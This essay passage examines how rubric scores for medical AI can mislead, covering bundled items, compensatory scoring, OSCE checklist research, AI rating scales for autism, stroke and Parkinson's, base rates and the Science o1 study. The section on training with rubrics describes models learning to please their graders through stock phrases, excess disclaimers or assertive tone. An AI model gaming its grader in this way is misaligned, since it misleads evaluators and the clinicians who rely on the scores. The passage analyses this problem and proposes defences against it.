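The scores moved as predicted. In conversations with an "at least one of" item, replies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 8.4 points when the same model graded them and 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 did. Splitting "all of" items raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that contained them. The changes were smaller across the whole benchmark because many conversations have no bundled item. Scores fell by 3.1 to 6.0 points for "at least one of" items and rose by 2.7 points for "all of" items.

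Dixit and Hosseini compared six models on 512 shared conversations, using two graders. Splitting every bundled item lowered the models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking. Under one grader, the best and worst models were 12.7 points apart, so such small drops across all the models were unlikely to reorder them. When the researchers added a seventh model, on fewer conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. Bundling therefore matters little to someone choosing between clearly separated models, but it matters more to someone who reads 54% as the share of physicians' requirements that a model satisfies.

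On MentalHealthBench, splitting raised most models' scores, by up to 1.75 points. This result differs from HealthBench Professional's because penalties make up 53% of the "at least one of" items in MentalHealthBench but only 11% in HealthBench Professional. On LiveMedBench, scores changed by less than a point.

Splitting a rubric item doesn't necessarily make the score more accurate. Dixit and Hosseini accept that a physician may have meant "at least one of", yet advise benchmark writers to separate bundled requirements. That is good advice for items that combine independent tasks, but not for items that list acceptable alternatives. If a rubric gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance or go to the nearest emergency department, a reply that sensibly recommends one of them would get only 5 after the item is split. A clinician has to decide which kind of item it is. The experiment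 also tested only bundling, so we don't know whether the other seven flaws change scores.

### When strengths make up for a fatal omission

Most rubric-graded benchmarks add up the points, so strength on some items makes up for failure on others. This is called compensatory scoring. It is why the two chest-pain replies tie at 50%, even though the one in jargon is far better for someone having a heart attack, because it urges emergency care and the plain-language one does not.

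One remedy is to give the emergency item more weight. But HealthBench allows at most 10 points per item, so a single item counts for less as the rubric gets longer. If a rubric has 60 positive points, a reply can miss a 10-point emergency item and still score 83%.

Another remedy is to deduct points for the omission as well as withholding them, as HealthBench's haemophilia rubric does. With an extra deduction of 10 points for not urging emergency care, the plain-language reply to the chest-pain message falls to 0% and the other reply stays at 50%. RIFT would class this double counting as a flaw, although it improves the scoring here. This remedy, too, has less effect in a long rubric. With 60 points available, a reply that misses only the emergency item would still score 67% after the deduction.

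A cap avoids this problem. The benchmark's builders choose a critical item and a limit *c*, and a reply that misses the item cannot score above the limit, however well it does elsewhere:

$$s' = \begin{cases} \min(s, c) & \text{if the reply misses the critical item} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a cap of 20% on missed emergencies, the plain-language reply scores 20% and the jargon reply keeps its 50%.

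The drawback of a cap is that the score then depends heavily on one mark. If the AI grader wrongly decides that a perfect reply did not urge emergency care, the reply loses 50 points under ordinary addition but 80 under the cap. Even the best grader in the Japanese study described earlier changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it marked the same replies again. A benchmark with caps should therefore probably have a physician or several graders check the critical items. A cap also doesn't discourage a model from telling everyone to go to hospital.

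### Do models fail the items that matter most?

Compensatory scoring is most misleading when models do well on minor items and badly on important ones. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) report this pattern in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 rubric items, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Experts then marked the replies of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

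| Weight | Items | Share met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0–90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3–45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8–38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4–41.7% |

The figures support a narrower conclusion than Ismail and colleagues draw when they call this an inversion of clinical priority. There were only ten trivial items. The models did about as badly on items of middling weight as on critical ones, so performance did not fall steadily as the stakes rose. The divide between form and content is clearer. All three models met every item on style and seven of the eight on following instructions, but only 28.5% to 42.3% of the items on reasoning.

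The choice of scenarios also lowered the critical-item figure. Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. Critical items carry about 70% of the points, so this rule tended to select scenarios where the models missed them. One obstetric scenario had a particularly large effect, because all three models missed 33 of its 38 critical items. According to the published counts, each model met somewhere between 43% and 64% of the critical items in the remaining scenarios.

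The errors are still instructive. In one scenario, a blood marker of fluid overload had nearly halved since the patient was admitted with heart failure, but none of the models treated the fall as evidence against that diagnosis. The obstetric patient had asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The models ruled out the drug labetalol because of her asthma, which a non-specialist could easily mistake for caution, but the rubric required them to weigh the drug's benefits against the risk of an asthma attack.

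Compensation hardly affects the overall scores in this study, because the ten trivial items are together worth only as much as two critical ones. It can affect scores more in a benchmark without weights. In ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark from Zheng and colleagues, each of the 2,500 cases has 30 items of equal value. Averaged over 11 models, replies met 60.2% of the generic items, such as clear communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the items on clinical content. This gap is much stronger evidence of compensation than the ten trivial items can provide.

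Zheng and colleagues propose a threshold as a remedy. A reply that meets *h* of the 30 items receives

$$\frac{\max(0,\; h-9)}{21}$$

so it gets no credit until it meets ten items. They chose ten because physicians' own answers to a sample of the cases met 10.19 items on average. A reply that meets 9 items scores 0 instead of 30%, and one that meets 20 scores 52% instead of 67%.

On this scale the 11 models scored between 17.8% and 32.9%, compared with 39.6% to 52.1% by simple percentage. Most of this gap of about 20 points comes from the formula, though Zheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign that many replies earn scattered points without reaching the threshold. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the items and scored 32.9% on the new scale. A model that met 52.1% of the items in every case would never fall below the threshold, but it would score only about 31.6%, slightly less than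 GPT-5.2.

An erratic model can even score higher than a consistent one under this formula. A model that met all 30 items in half the cases and none in the other half would average 50%, while a model that met 15 items in every case would average 29%.

Other results from ClinConsensus are better evidence of thin answers. Of 27,500 replies, 2,608 met eight or nine items and so fell just short of the threshold, and 80.4% of the items they missed were specific to the case. In about half of the cases, a reply could reach the threshold on generic items alone, but only about 1% of the replies that passed did so.

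The threshold doesn't protect against a missed emergency, because any ten items are enough to meet it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and they leave weighted items and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Thresholds and caps therefore solve different problems, and a benchmark could use both.

### What medical examiners learned from checklists

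Medical schools dealt with these questions long before AI benchmarks existed. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates rotate through timed stations, many with a person trained to play a patient. An examiner marks each performance against a checklist, which works much like a rubric, or gives a global rating, an overall judgment on a scale.

Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, examined how much weights matter by rescoring a final-year examination at the University of Leeds with a simpler scheme that gave every item the same value. The overall pass rate barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.7%, but eight candidates, 3% of the total, received a different decision about whether they had to sit further stations. By a rough estimate, they were 30% of the candidates near the pass mark. The simpler scheme also removed partial credit,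 so the weights were not the only cause. As with bundled items in HealthBench Professional, a scoring change that hardly affects the overall results can still matter a good deal where scores are close.

Some institutions also make candidates pass a minimum number of stations. Homer and colleagues explain that this rule prevents a brilliant performance at one station from making up for failure at many others. The rule resembles a cap, but it applies to whole stations, so a candidate could still pass a station despite a serious omission.

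More fundamentally, a checklist may reward the wrong kind of performance. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared medical students on clinical placements, trainee family doctors and experienced family physicians. According to Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, the experienced physicians scored significantly lower than both other groups on checklists but significantly higher on overall ratings.

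Mahmoud's explanation is that beginners gather a lot of information without much structure because they don't yet know what will matter, while experts respond to early clues, skip less relevant steps and reach a diagnosis faster. A checklist gives points for each step, so experts lose points for steps they had good reason to skip. A physician who hears about a tight chest and an aching arm may well call an ambulance before asking anything else, which would earn no more than half the points on the chest-pain rubric.

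The same effect may help explain why the physicians in the Chinese study met only 34% of the items. All 11 models exceeded that figure on the full benchmark.

The 1999 result came from only two psychiatry stations, so it is unclear how general it is. In 2019 Wood and Pugh reported a broader test, with 27 stations and internal medicine trainees in their first to fourth years. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13 stations. This is good evidence that checklists can measure growing skill. It doesn't directly contradict the 1999 finding, however, because the reversal had appeared among experienced physicians, and all the candidates in the 2019 study were still in training.

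Several studies have found that checklist scores and broader ratings largely agree. Mahmoud examined 71 final-year students and found a correlation of 0.858 between checklist scores and ratings across several broad areas of skill. The same examiner gave both marks, which probably raised the correlation. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) found that, across 20 stations, the share of variation that the two scores had in common ranged from 35% at a physical examination station to 87% at a station on managing a patient's treatment. The low figure may be weak evidence about checklists, because students averaged 98% at that station, which left little variation for the two scores to share.

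Other results favour global ratings. Regehr and colleagues found in 1998 that experts' global ratings of surgical skill were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and had better evidence of validity. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (2015), Read, Bell and colleagues had 12 raters watch the same videos of veterinary students. With experienced raters, reliability was 0.86 for global ratings and 0.76 for checklists. With novices, it was 0.70 for global ratings and 0.42 for checklists. But the raters always completed the checklist first, which may have made their global ratings more consistent.

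Benchmark builders can't simply switch to global ratings. In the study of health assistants discussed earlier, an AI grader using broad principles agreed with experts much less than one using specific items. An overall rating also leaves more room for fluent writing to influence the grader. Keeping the checklist but choosing its items better may be more promising. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical examinations, in which items that distinguish between competing diagnoses gave more generalisable scores than lists that covered everything. For the person with the tight chest, such a list might give credit for asking whether the pain gets worse with exertion or with pressing on the chest, and omit questions that would be the same for any patient.

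### Training on the rubric

Candidates adapt to the way examiners mark them. Mahmoud describes an experiment in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on the broader ratings, while students who expected the ratings did the reverse. The first group asked many closed questions to collect facts, and the second asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient. The form they expected changed their behaviour, though presumably not their knowledge.

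AI developers can produce a much stronger version of this effect, because they can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. In Rubrics as Rewards, a method Gunjal and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model marks replies against rubric items written for each prompt, and the marks become rewards for the model being trained. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea in *Health-SCORE* to reduce the cost of writing a new rubric for every conversation. They grouped HealthBench items that expressed the same idea in different words and reduced them to 29 general principles, such as staying faithful to the available evidence.

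Training then proceeds in rounds. For each prompt, a language model selects the principles that apply, and the model in training writes several replies. An AI grader marks every reply against the selected principles. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c$$

where *C* is the set of selected principles and $s_c$ is +1 if the reply meets a desirable one, −1 if it meets an undesirable one and 0 otherwise. The training program compares each reply's reward with those of the other replies to the same prompt. It then adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

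Every selected principle counts equally in this reward. If a developer rewarded a model on the five chest-pain items with equal weights, the plain-language reply without emergency advice would earn 3/5 = 0.6 and the reply that only urges emergency care would earn 1/5 = 0.2, so training would push the model towards the more dangerous reply. Yang and colleagues used HealthBench's original weights for evaluation, and they suggest more expressive rewards for future work.

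Their method raised scores considerably. Models trained on the selected principles outperformed models trained on generic rubrics or on rubrics written by a language model, and they came close to models trained on the physicians' own items. The advantage held on HealthBench conversations not used in training and on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with a different kind of rubric. This suggests that the models learned something more general than how to satisfy HealthBench's items. But AI graders did all the marking, so the higher scores may partly reflect those graders' preferences rather than better replies.

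Scores can also rise without any training. Yang and colleagues put the principles into the prompts of existing models. On HealthBench's health data tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.486 when the prompt contained all 29 principles and 0.597 when it contained only the relevant ones. The model was the same in both conditions, so the 11-point gain cannot reflect a difference in medical knowledge. The higher-scoring replies may well be more useful, since a reminder to ask for missing information would help many doctors too. Even so, part of the score depends on how well a model can identify what the markers reward.

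A score means less once a developer has optimised a model for it. A model that asks when the chest pain began, without having been trained to, probably asks other sensible questions as well. If training rewards that one question, the model can learn to ask it every time without improving in any other way. It still meets the rubric item, but that is now little evidence about the other questions it asks. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

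Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found a similar effect in seven fields, including mathematics, law and fiction. They compared models that predict people's preferences from written criteria with models that learn directly from the texts and judgments. Models that gave more weight to written criteria missed more of the preferences that such criteria do not capture. The study did not cover medicine, but the research on global ratings suggests that some aspects of clinical skill are also hard to put into a checklist.

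Training can also adapt a model to its grader. Yang and colleagues warn that a model might learn to use stock phrases, add too many disclaimers or focus on whatever the grader detects most easily, while neglecting less obvious clinical points. Their trained models did not write longer replies, but Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out other shortcuts. If a grader scores an assertive tone as competence, as some AI graders do, training with it will reward assertiveness.

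Evaluators can write new rubric items to catch a model that has learned the old ones. A model that has learned what its grader tends to accept can still score well on new items, so evaluators also need a different grader, preferably a physician, since AI graders can share the same weaknesses. Yang and colleagues recommend independent items written by humans, adversarial test cases and a search for repetitive phrasing. HealthBench's rubrics are published, so developers can train on them, and anyone who reports a high HealthBench score should also disclose whether the model's developer did.

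## If an AI scores patients the way experts do, can it diagnose them?

Clinicians also use scoring protocols on patients. A therapist who watches a stroke survivor pick up a block gives the movement 0 to 3 points, and a psychologist who suspects autism rates a child's eye contact and play. AI systems can now apply many of these rating scales to video, speech or medical notes, and some agree very closely with experts. But experts use more than the score to reach a diagnosis, and a system that copies their scores also copies the scale's mistakes.

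### Scoring autism from home videos

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and history because no blood test or scan can diagnose it. Assessments take hours of a specialist's time, and the median age at diagnosis in the United States is over four years. To speed this up, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate children's behaviour in home videos, most about a minute and a half long (*Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, 2026).

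The researchers collected 595 videos: 261 from a US group (mostly recorded through a charades game for parents and children), 199 from YouTube and 135 from two hospitals in Bangladesh. Trained clinicians rated 30 behaviours in each video, such as imitation and showing objects to other people, usually on a scale from 0 to 3. They could also mark a behaviour as impossible to observe. The researchers used 400 videos to teach the model to reproduce these ratings, 96 to choose the best version of it and 99 for the final test. They never gave it the children's diagnoses during training.

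On the test videos, the model's average kappa (agreement beyond chance) with the clinicians rose from 0.40 before training to 0.56 after. Agreement improved on 27 of the 28 behaviours that the researchers could compare. The paper calls the result "clinician-grade", which seems fair. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* (Azizian, Honarmand and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, found that clinicians agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.58, although on different videos and with a very wide margin of error.

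Honarmand and colleagues then asked the model, in a separate test, whether each of the 99 children was autistic and compared its answers with the diagnoses on record.

| | Autistic children identified (of 49) | Other children wrongly flagged (of 50) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 16 | 6 | 60.6% |
| Model after training | 31 | 10 | 71.7% |

Learning to score like a clinician made the model better at diagnosis, even though nobody had trained it to diagnose. Its sensitivity, the share of autistic children it identified, nearly doubled to 63.3%, though it still missed 18 of the 49. Its specificity, the share of the other children it correctly cleared, fell from 88% to 80%.

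The clinicians did no better. Their overall impression from the videos was right for 69.7% of the children, and the published accuracy and F1 imply that they recognised only 25 or 26 of the 49 autistic children. Newer models may well agree with clinicians more closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro does, but a model that matched these clinicians' impressions perfectly would still miss about half of the autistic children, because a short video often doesn't show enough to recognise autism.

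The most accurate method separated scoring from diagnosis. The researchers fed the model's 30 ratings into a conventional statistical classifier trained on about 7,000 earlier sets of ratings. The classifier was correct for 76.8% of the children. It did about as well with the clinicians' ratings, though 99 children are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Honarmand and colleagues conclude that the language model should supply the ratings and such a classifier should make the diagnosis. Even then, they suggest using the result to decide which children a clinician should see sooner.

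### When the scale leaves out what matters

In stroke rehabilitation, a system can match experts' scores almost perfectly and still miss a distinction that affects treatment. After a stroke, some people regain control of an affected arm, while others learn to complete the same tasks with altered postures and movements. Ahmed and Rikakis (2026) explain in *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* that these two kinds of improvement have different prognoses and call for different treatment. Yet the Action Research Arm Test, a standard scale, gives credit for both alike.

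One AI system scored 788 exercises by 88 stroke survivors, using video from three cameras. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the exercises, with a kappa of 0.934. But even perfect agreement, a kappa of 1, would not help a therapist tell recovery from compensation, because the clinicians' scores don't contain that information.

Ahmed and Rikakis therefore had the system rate the quality of each movement as well. Therapists agreed less about quality, with kappas between them ranging from 0.27 to 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the overall score. So a therapist who wants to know why a patient has improved has to rely on the ratings for which expert judgment is the least certain standard.

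Even on the overall score, two therapists differed on 13.7% of 904 tasks. In those cases, the AI's score always matched one of theirs. Two different scores cover half of the options on a four-point scale, which makes these matches less impressive.

The same gap between score and diagnosis exists in neuropsychology. In the Rey-Osterrieth Complex Figure Test, patients copy an intricate line drawing and later redraw it from memory, and an examiner gives up to 2 points for each of its 18 parts. Andersen, Lundervold and Ronold (2026), in *Automated versus human scoring of the Rey-Osterrieth Complex Figure Test*, reviewed five studies of automated scoring, with more than 41,000 drawings in total. In one of the largest, a neural network scored more accurately than individual clinicians. Its totals differed from the average of several experts by about 1.1 points out of 36, compared with about 2.15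 for the clinicians. But a low total doesn't show whether the patient's problem is with visual memory, planning or reproducing shapes, let alone which disease is responsible. The review found limited evidence that automated scores are useful across disorders, and it recommends that the software support clinical judgement rather than replace it.

Reports of such systems can make agreement with manual scoring look like diagnostic accuracy. Another study in the review reported that its software detected impairment with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93.4%. It compared the software's results with the categories that manual scoring produced, so the figures show how well the software reproduced the manual result.

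### What a diagnosis needs besides the score

The developers of autism scales don't intend clinicians to diagnose from a score. The best-known scale is the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which a trained examiner sets up social situations and rates how the person responds. Two of its co-authors, Bishop and Lord, write in *Best practices and processes for assessment of autism spectrum disorder* (2023) that such instruments were designed to aid clinicians and were not meant even to confirm a diagnosis. A Scottish guide to using the current version with adults (NAIT, 2022) also warns against treating it as a stand-alone diagnostic measure.

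The official guideline for England, NICE's *Autism spectrum disorder in under 19s* (2011), applies the same rule to every diagnostic tool. BMJ Best Practice's *NICE summary* explains that a child can score positive without being autistic, or negative and still be autistic. The guideline also tells clinicians not to rule out autism because a child makes good eye contact, smiles at family members or reportedly plays pretend games. A home video of a child relaxing with a parent may well show all of these behaviours.

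A clinician would want to know when the behaviour began, whether it also occurs at school and how the child has developed. A short clip can't show any of this. It will also often miss rare behaviours such as self-injury, for which Honarmand and colleagues suggest longer recordings and information from parents.

The clinician also has to consider other explanations. A child who doesn't respond to their name might be autistic, hard of hearing or simply absorbed in a toy, and the accurate rating would be "does not respond" in each case. Parkinson's disease and arthritis can both slow finger tapping.

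Many studies make this problem easier by leaving out the people whose symptoms are hardest to interpret. Honarmand and colleagues used all 144 of their videos of children classed as neither autistic nor neurotypical (developing typically) for training and validation, so the final test contained none. The Korean study *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos* (2025) compared 253 autistic children with 257 typically developing ones. A Thai study, *Screening for Parkinson’s disease using “computer vision”*, excluded healthy volunteers who moved slowly, as well as patients with weakness or joint problems. Such tests show whether a system can tell people with a condition from people with no obvious problem, but a specialist clinic has to distinguish the condition from others that resemble it.

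A system's measured accuracy also depends on the people and recordings in the test. Azizian and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, on 50 YouTube videos selected partly because the child's face and hands were clearly visible. It classified 90% of the children correctly. In the 2026 test, the untrained model classified only 60.6% correctly. The instructions may have differed somewhat, but the children and the recordings probably account for most of the gap.

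Comparing the AI with specialists doesn't solve this if the specialists see only what the AI sees. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that estimates the risk of Parkinson's from webcam recordings of people smiling, tapping their fingers and reading a sentence aloud. The tool was right about 80% of the time. Its kappa with three specialists, who watched videos of 30 participants, was 0.59. The specialists hadn't taken a history or examined anyone, so the comparison shows how well the tool agrees with an expert's first impression, which might differ from the diagnosis the expert would make after doing both.

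### How common the condition is

Even a very accurate scale gives misleading results if the user ignores how common the condition is. Suppose a scale has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and that an AI copies its scores perfectly. If a share *p* of the people tested have the condition, the chance that someone with a positive result has it is

$$P(\text{condition} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

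The numerator is the share of people who have the condition and test positive. The denominator adds the 20% of unaffected people who also test positive. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people in a clinic where half have the condition, and to 1,000 people in a population where 2% do.

| | Clinic (50% affected) | Population (2% affected) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people with a positive result | 450 of 500 | 18 of 20 |
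| Unaffected people with a positive result | 100 of 500 | 196 of 980 |
| Chance of the condition after a positive result | 450/550 = 82% | 18/214 = 8% |
| Chance of the condition after a negative result | 50/450 = 11% | 2/786 = 0.3% |

The AI, the scale and the agreement between them are identical in both columns. A positive result is right about 82% of the time in the clinic but only 8% of the time in the population, where unaffected people are so numerous that false positives far outnumber true ones. A positive result in the population is still informative, because it raises the chance of the condition from 2% to 8%, but 8% is far too low for a diagnosis.

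The autism model shows the same effect. In the test set, where about half the children were autistic, 31 of its 41 positive answers were correct, or 76%. Honarmand and colleagues give the prevalence among US children as 1 in 31, or 100 in 3,100. If the model performed as well as it did in the test, it would identify about 63 of those 100 autistic children and wrongly flag 600 of the other 3,000. Only about 10% of its positive answers would be correct.

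That assumption is doubtful, and it can fail in a clinic too. A higher proportion of the children seen in a clinic are autistic, which makes a positive result more trustworthy, but the other children often have developmental problems. If these problems lowered the hypothetical scale's specificity from 80% to 50%, a positive result in the clinic would be right 64% of the time rather than 82%.

### From a probability to a treatment

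Suppose that we do know the probability of disease. Whether to treat still depends on what treatment would do. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. Treating is better than not treating when the benefit is larger:

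$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the table above, even people who test negative in the clinic have an 11% chance of the disease, so a doctor should treat everyone there. In the population, even people who test positive have only an 8% chance, so the doctor should treat no one. The score therefore doesn't change any treatment decisions in either place, even though the scale is reasonably accurate and the AI copies it perfectly.

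With a more dangerous treatment, whose harm equals its benefit, the threshold rises to 50%. The score then determines who is treated in the clinic, where the probability of disease is 82% after one result and 11% after the other, but it still doesn't change who is treated in the population.

The rule is simplified. It assumes the only options are to treat now or not at all, but a doctor can often order another test first. Benefit and harm also vary with factors such as the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes. A symptom rating scale rarely records any of these, so an AI that has learned only the scale can't apply the rule on its own.

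Researchers can check whether a model would improve decisions by calculating its net benefit. This is the number of people with the disease whom a policy would treat, minus the number without it whom it would also treat, with each of the latter weighted by *H*/*B*. In the clinic with the 10% threshold, treating according to the scale has a net benefit of 450 − 100/9, or about 439, which is lower than the 500 − 500/9, or about 444, from treating everyone. Few studies do this analysis. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of medical data, such as scans and health records. An estimated 22% assessed whether the model could improve decisions, and none tested it on new patients as they came in. Yet well over 80% claimed that their model was potentially useful in the clinic or would improve care.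 Most of these models predict disease directly rather than filling in a rating scale, but the step from prediction to treatment is the same.

### What good agreement is useful for

A score may justify a less drastic step, such as referral to a specialist, even when it can't settle a diagnosis or a treatment. If the benefit of finding a case is 19 times the harm of an unnecessary specialist appointment, the threshold for referral is a 5% chance of having the condition. In the population with 2% prevalence, people with a positive result have an 8% chance, which is above the threshold, and people with a negative result have a 0.3% chance, which is well below it. This is the best argument for using such systems in triage, which decides who needs a closer look and how soon.

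Triage can also tolerate some scoring errors, as long as they don't move a patient across the cut-off. In *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* (2025), a voice assistant guided users through a stroke assessment of simulated patients. The total score was correct in only 5 of 10 cases, but the system identified 6 of the 7 strokes. Ten simulated cases can't show that the system is safe, and missing one stroke in seven would be a serious failure if the result led someone not to call an ambulance.

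Agreement with experts is most directly useful for tracking whether a patient with a known diagnosis is getting better or worse. The review *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson's Disease* describes a system that scored slowness of movement in 628 people with Parkinson's. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was 0.74. These patients already have a diagnosis, so the system doesn't need to provide one. Even if it always scored a little too high, it could still show that someone had declined since the previous visit.

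AI has an advantage here because it scores consistently. In *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* (Kleiman, 2026), five models from 2024 scored picture descriptions by 25 people, about half of whom had probable Alzheimer's disease. The best models were about as accurate as the human raters. When each model scored the same descriptions three times, its intraclass correlation was between 0.89 and 0.96, compared with 0.35 among three human raters. The comparison favors the models because it sets one model's repeated scores against the scores of three different people. Still, it shows that a hospital using one model would get more consistent scores than one whose patients see a different rater at each visit.

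An AI's scores may be less consistent when the model changes. Azizian and colleagues found kappas of 0.92 to nearly 1 when a Gemini model rated the same videos again, but only 0.64 between different Gemini models. Honarmand and colleagues warn that a vendor can update a commercial model without telling its users. After such an update, a patient's score might change between visits even if their condition has not.

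Researchers also need large numbers of consistent scores. The modified Rankin scale, which rates disability after a stroke, is often the main outcome in clinical trials, but working it out from medical records is slow and raters vary. In *Assessment of the Modified Rankin Scale in Electronic Health Records*, Silva, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score patients from their records. As with benchmark averages, scoring many patients largely cancels out random errors but not systematic ones. If a model scored one hospital's style of note-taking more leniently than another's, a study comparing the two hospitals could find a difference in recovery that didn't exist.

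## Does a high rubric score mean that diagnosis and treatment decisions are right?

An AI that fills in a rating scale leaves the diagnosis to someone else. Other tests ask the AI to diagnose a patient and decide what to do next, and experts mark the answer. The task takes three skills. Faced with a tight chest and an aching arm, a doctor has to name the possible causes, such as a heart attack or a strained muscle. If an electrocardiogram comes back normal, the doctor has to lower the estimated chance of a heart attack, but a normal tracing doesn't rule one out. Then the doctor has to choose a plan. A named cause is usually right or wrong, but several plans may be defensible. If the first tests are reassuring, one cardiologist might reasonably order an exercise test and another a scan of the coronary arteries.

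### The *Science* study

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of AI with physicians on such tasks. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview on five sets of written cases and the full o1 model on the records of real emergency patients. Both models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher, but the questions about what the scores mean would be the same.

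| Cases | What the graders marked | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | 78.3% | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| 20 simulated encounters | Answers with a perfect mark for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| 5 management cases | Share of rubric points (median) | 89% | 34% |
| 6 diagnostic cases | Share of rubric points (median) | 97% | 74% |
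| 5 cases about probabilities | Distance from reference probabilities | Usually closer | Usually further away |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | Correct or very close diagnosis in a list of up to five | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

The management result has attracted the most attention. Each case consists of a patient description and a series of questions about what to do next. Twenty-five physician experts helped develop the cases and their scoring for an earlier trial. In that trial, physicians using only conventional references scored 34%, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. After adjusting for differences between cases and participants, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that o1-preview scored 48.4 percentage points higher than the physicians without AI (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5).

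The AI's lead over doctors was much smaller in the emergency comparison, at 12 to 17 points, and the two results come from very different methods. They therefore don't establish that the AI chooses the right treatment far more often than a doctor does.

### Does the management score reward long lists?

Allen Li argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, also posted as a letter on the *Science* website, that the management rubric rewards listing things. Its first sample question, on how to investigate unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns 1 point, and so does checking whether the patient has enough food at home. An answer loses no points for needless tests, however many it includes. A question about antibiotics is graded more strictly, but a clinically wrong choice still earns zero rather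 than a penalty.

A simplified version shows how much this could matter. Suppose a rubric lists 19 useful steps worth 1 point each, and three invented answers cover them as follows.

| Invented answer | Steps listed | Useful steps | Rubric score | Share of the list that is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused plan | 6 | 6 | 32% | 100% |
| Thorough plan | 20 | 17 | 89% | 85% |
| Indiscriminate plan | 60 | 17 | 89% | 28% |

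The thorough and indiscriminate plans get the same rubric score, even though the indiscriminate plan has 43 needless steps. If each of those steps is a test with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the patient has about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm, which may lead to further tests or a biopsy. The focused plan could be the best of the three, because a sensible doctor often orders a few tests and waits for the results before ordering more.

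So an additive rubric could produce a gap like the published one without any difference in judgement. It is harder to say whether it did so here, and some of Li's evidence is weaker than he suggests.

He points to a patient with Crohn's disease, for whom o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a bone marrow biopsy. Graders still rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. The case is one of the journal puzzles, for which graders judged 87.5% of the model's test plans to be correct. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reproduces the plan, which suggests the biopsy only if other findings point to leukaemia. The scale doesn't penalise long lists, but a long list doesn't guarantee a good mark. For another patient in the preprint, the model listed 20 tests but left out the one that mattered,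 the blood ammonia level, and the graders gave it zero.

Li also argues that the AI's lead is small or absent wherever the scoring requires focused judgement. One of his examples is the set of six diagnostic cases, which required only three diagnoses and three next steps. o1-preview's lead over physicians on these cases was not statistically significant. But the estimated lead was 20.2 points (confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9), which looks more like a substantial lead measured on too few cases than a small lead.

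Another of his examples is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, such as a heart attack, that an answer included at triage in the simulated encounters. The model had no significant lead on this measure either. But it is a poor example of focused judgement, because a longer list would catch more of the dangerous diagnoses. If long lists explained the AI's success, it should have done especially well here. The model gave only 18 answers, though, so the result is weak evidence either way.

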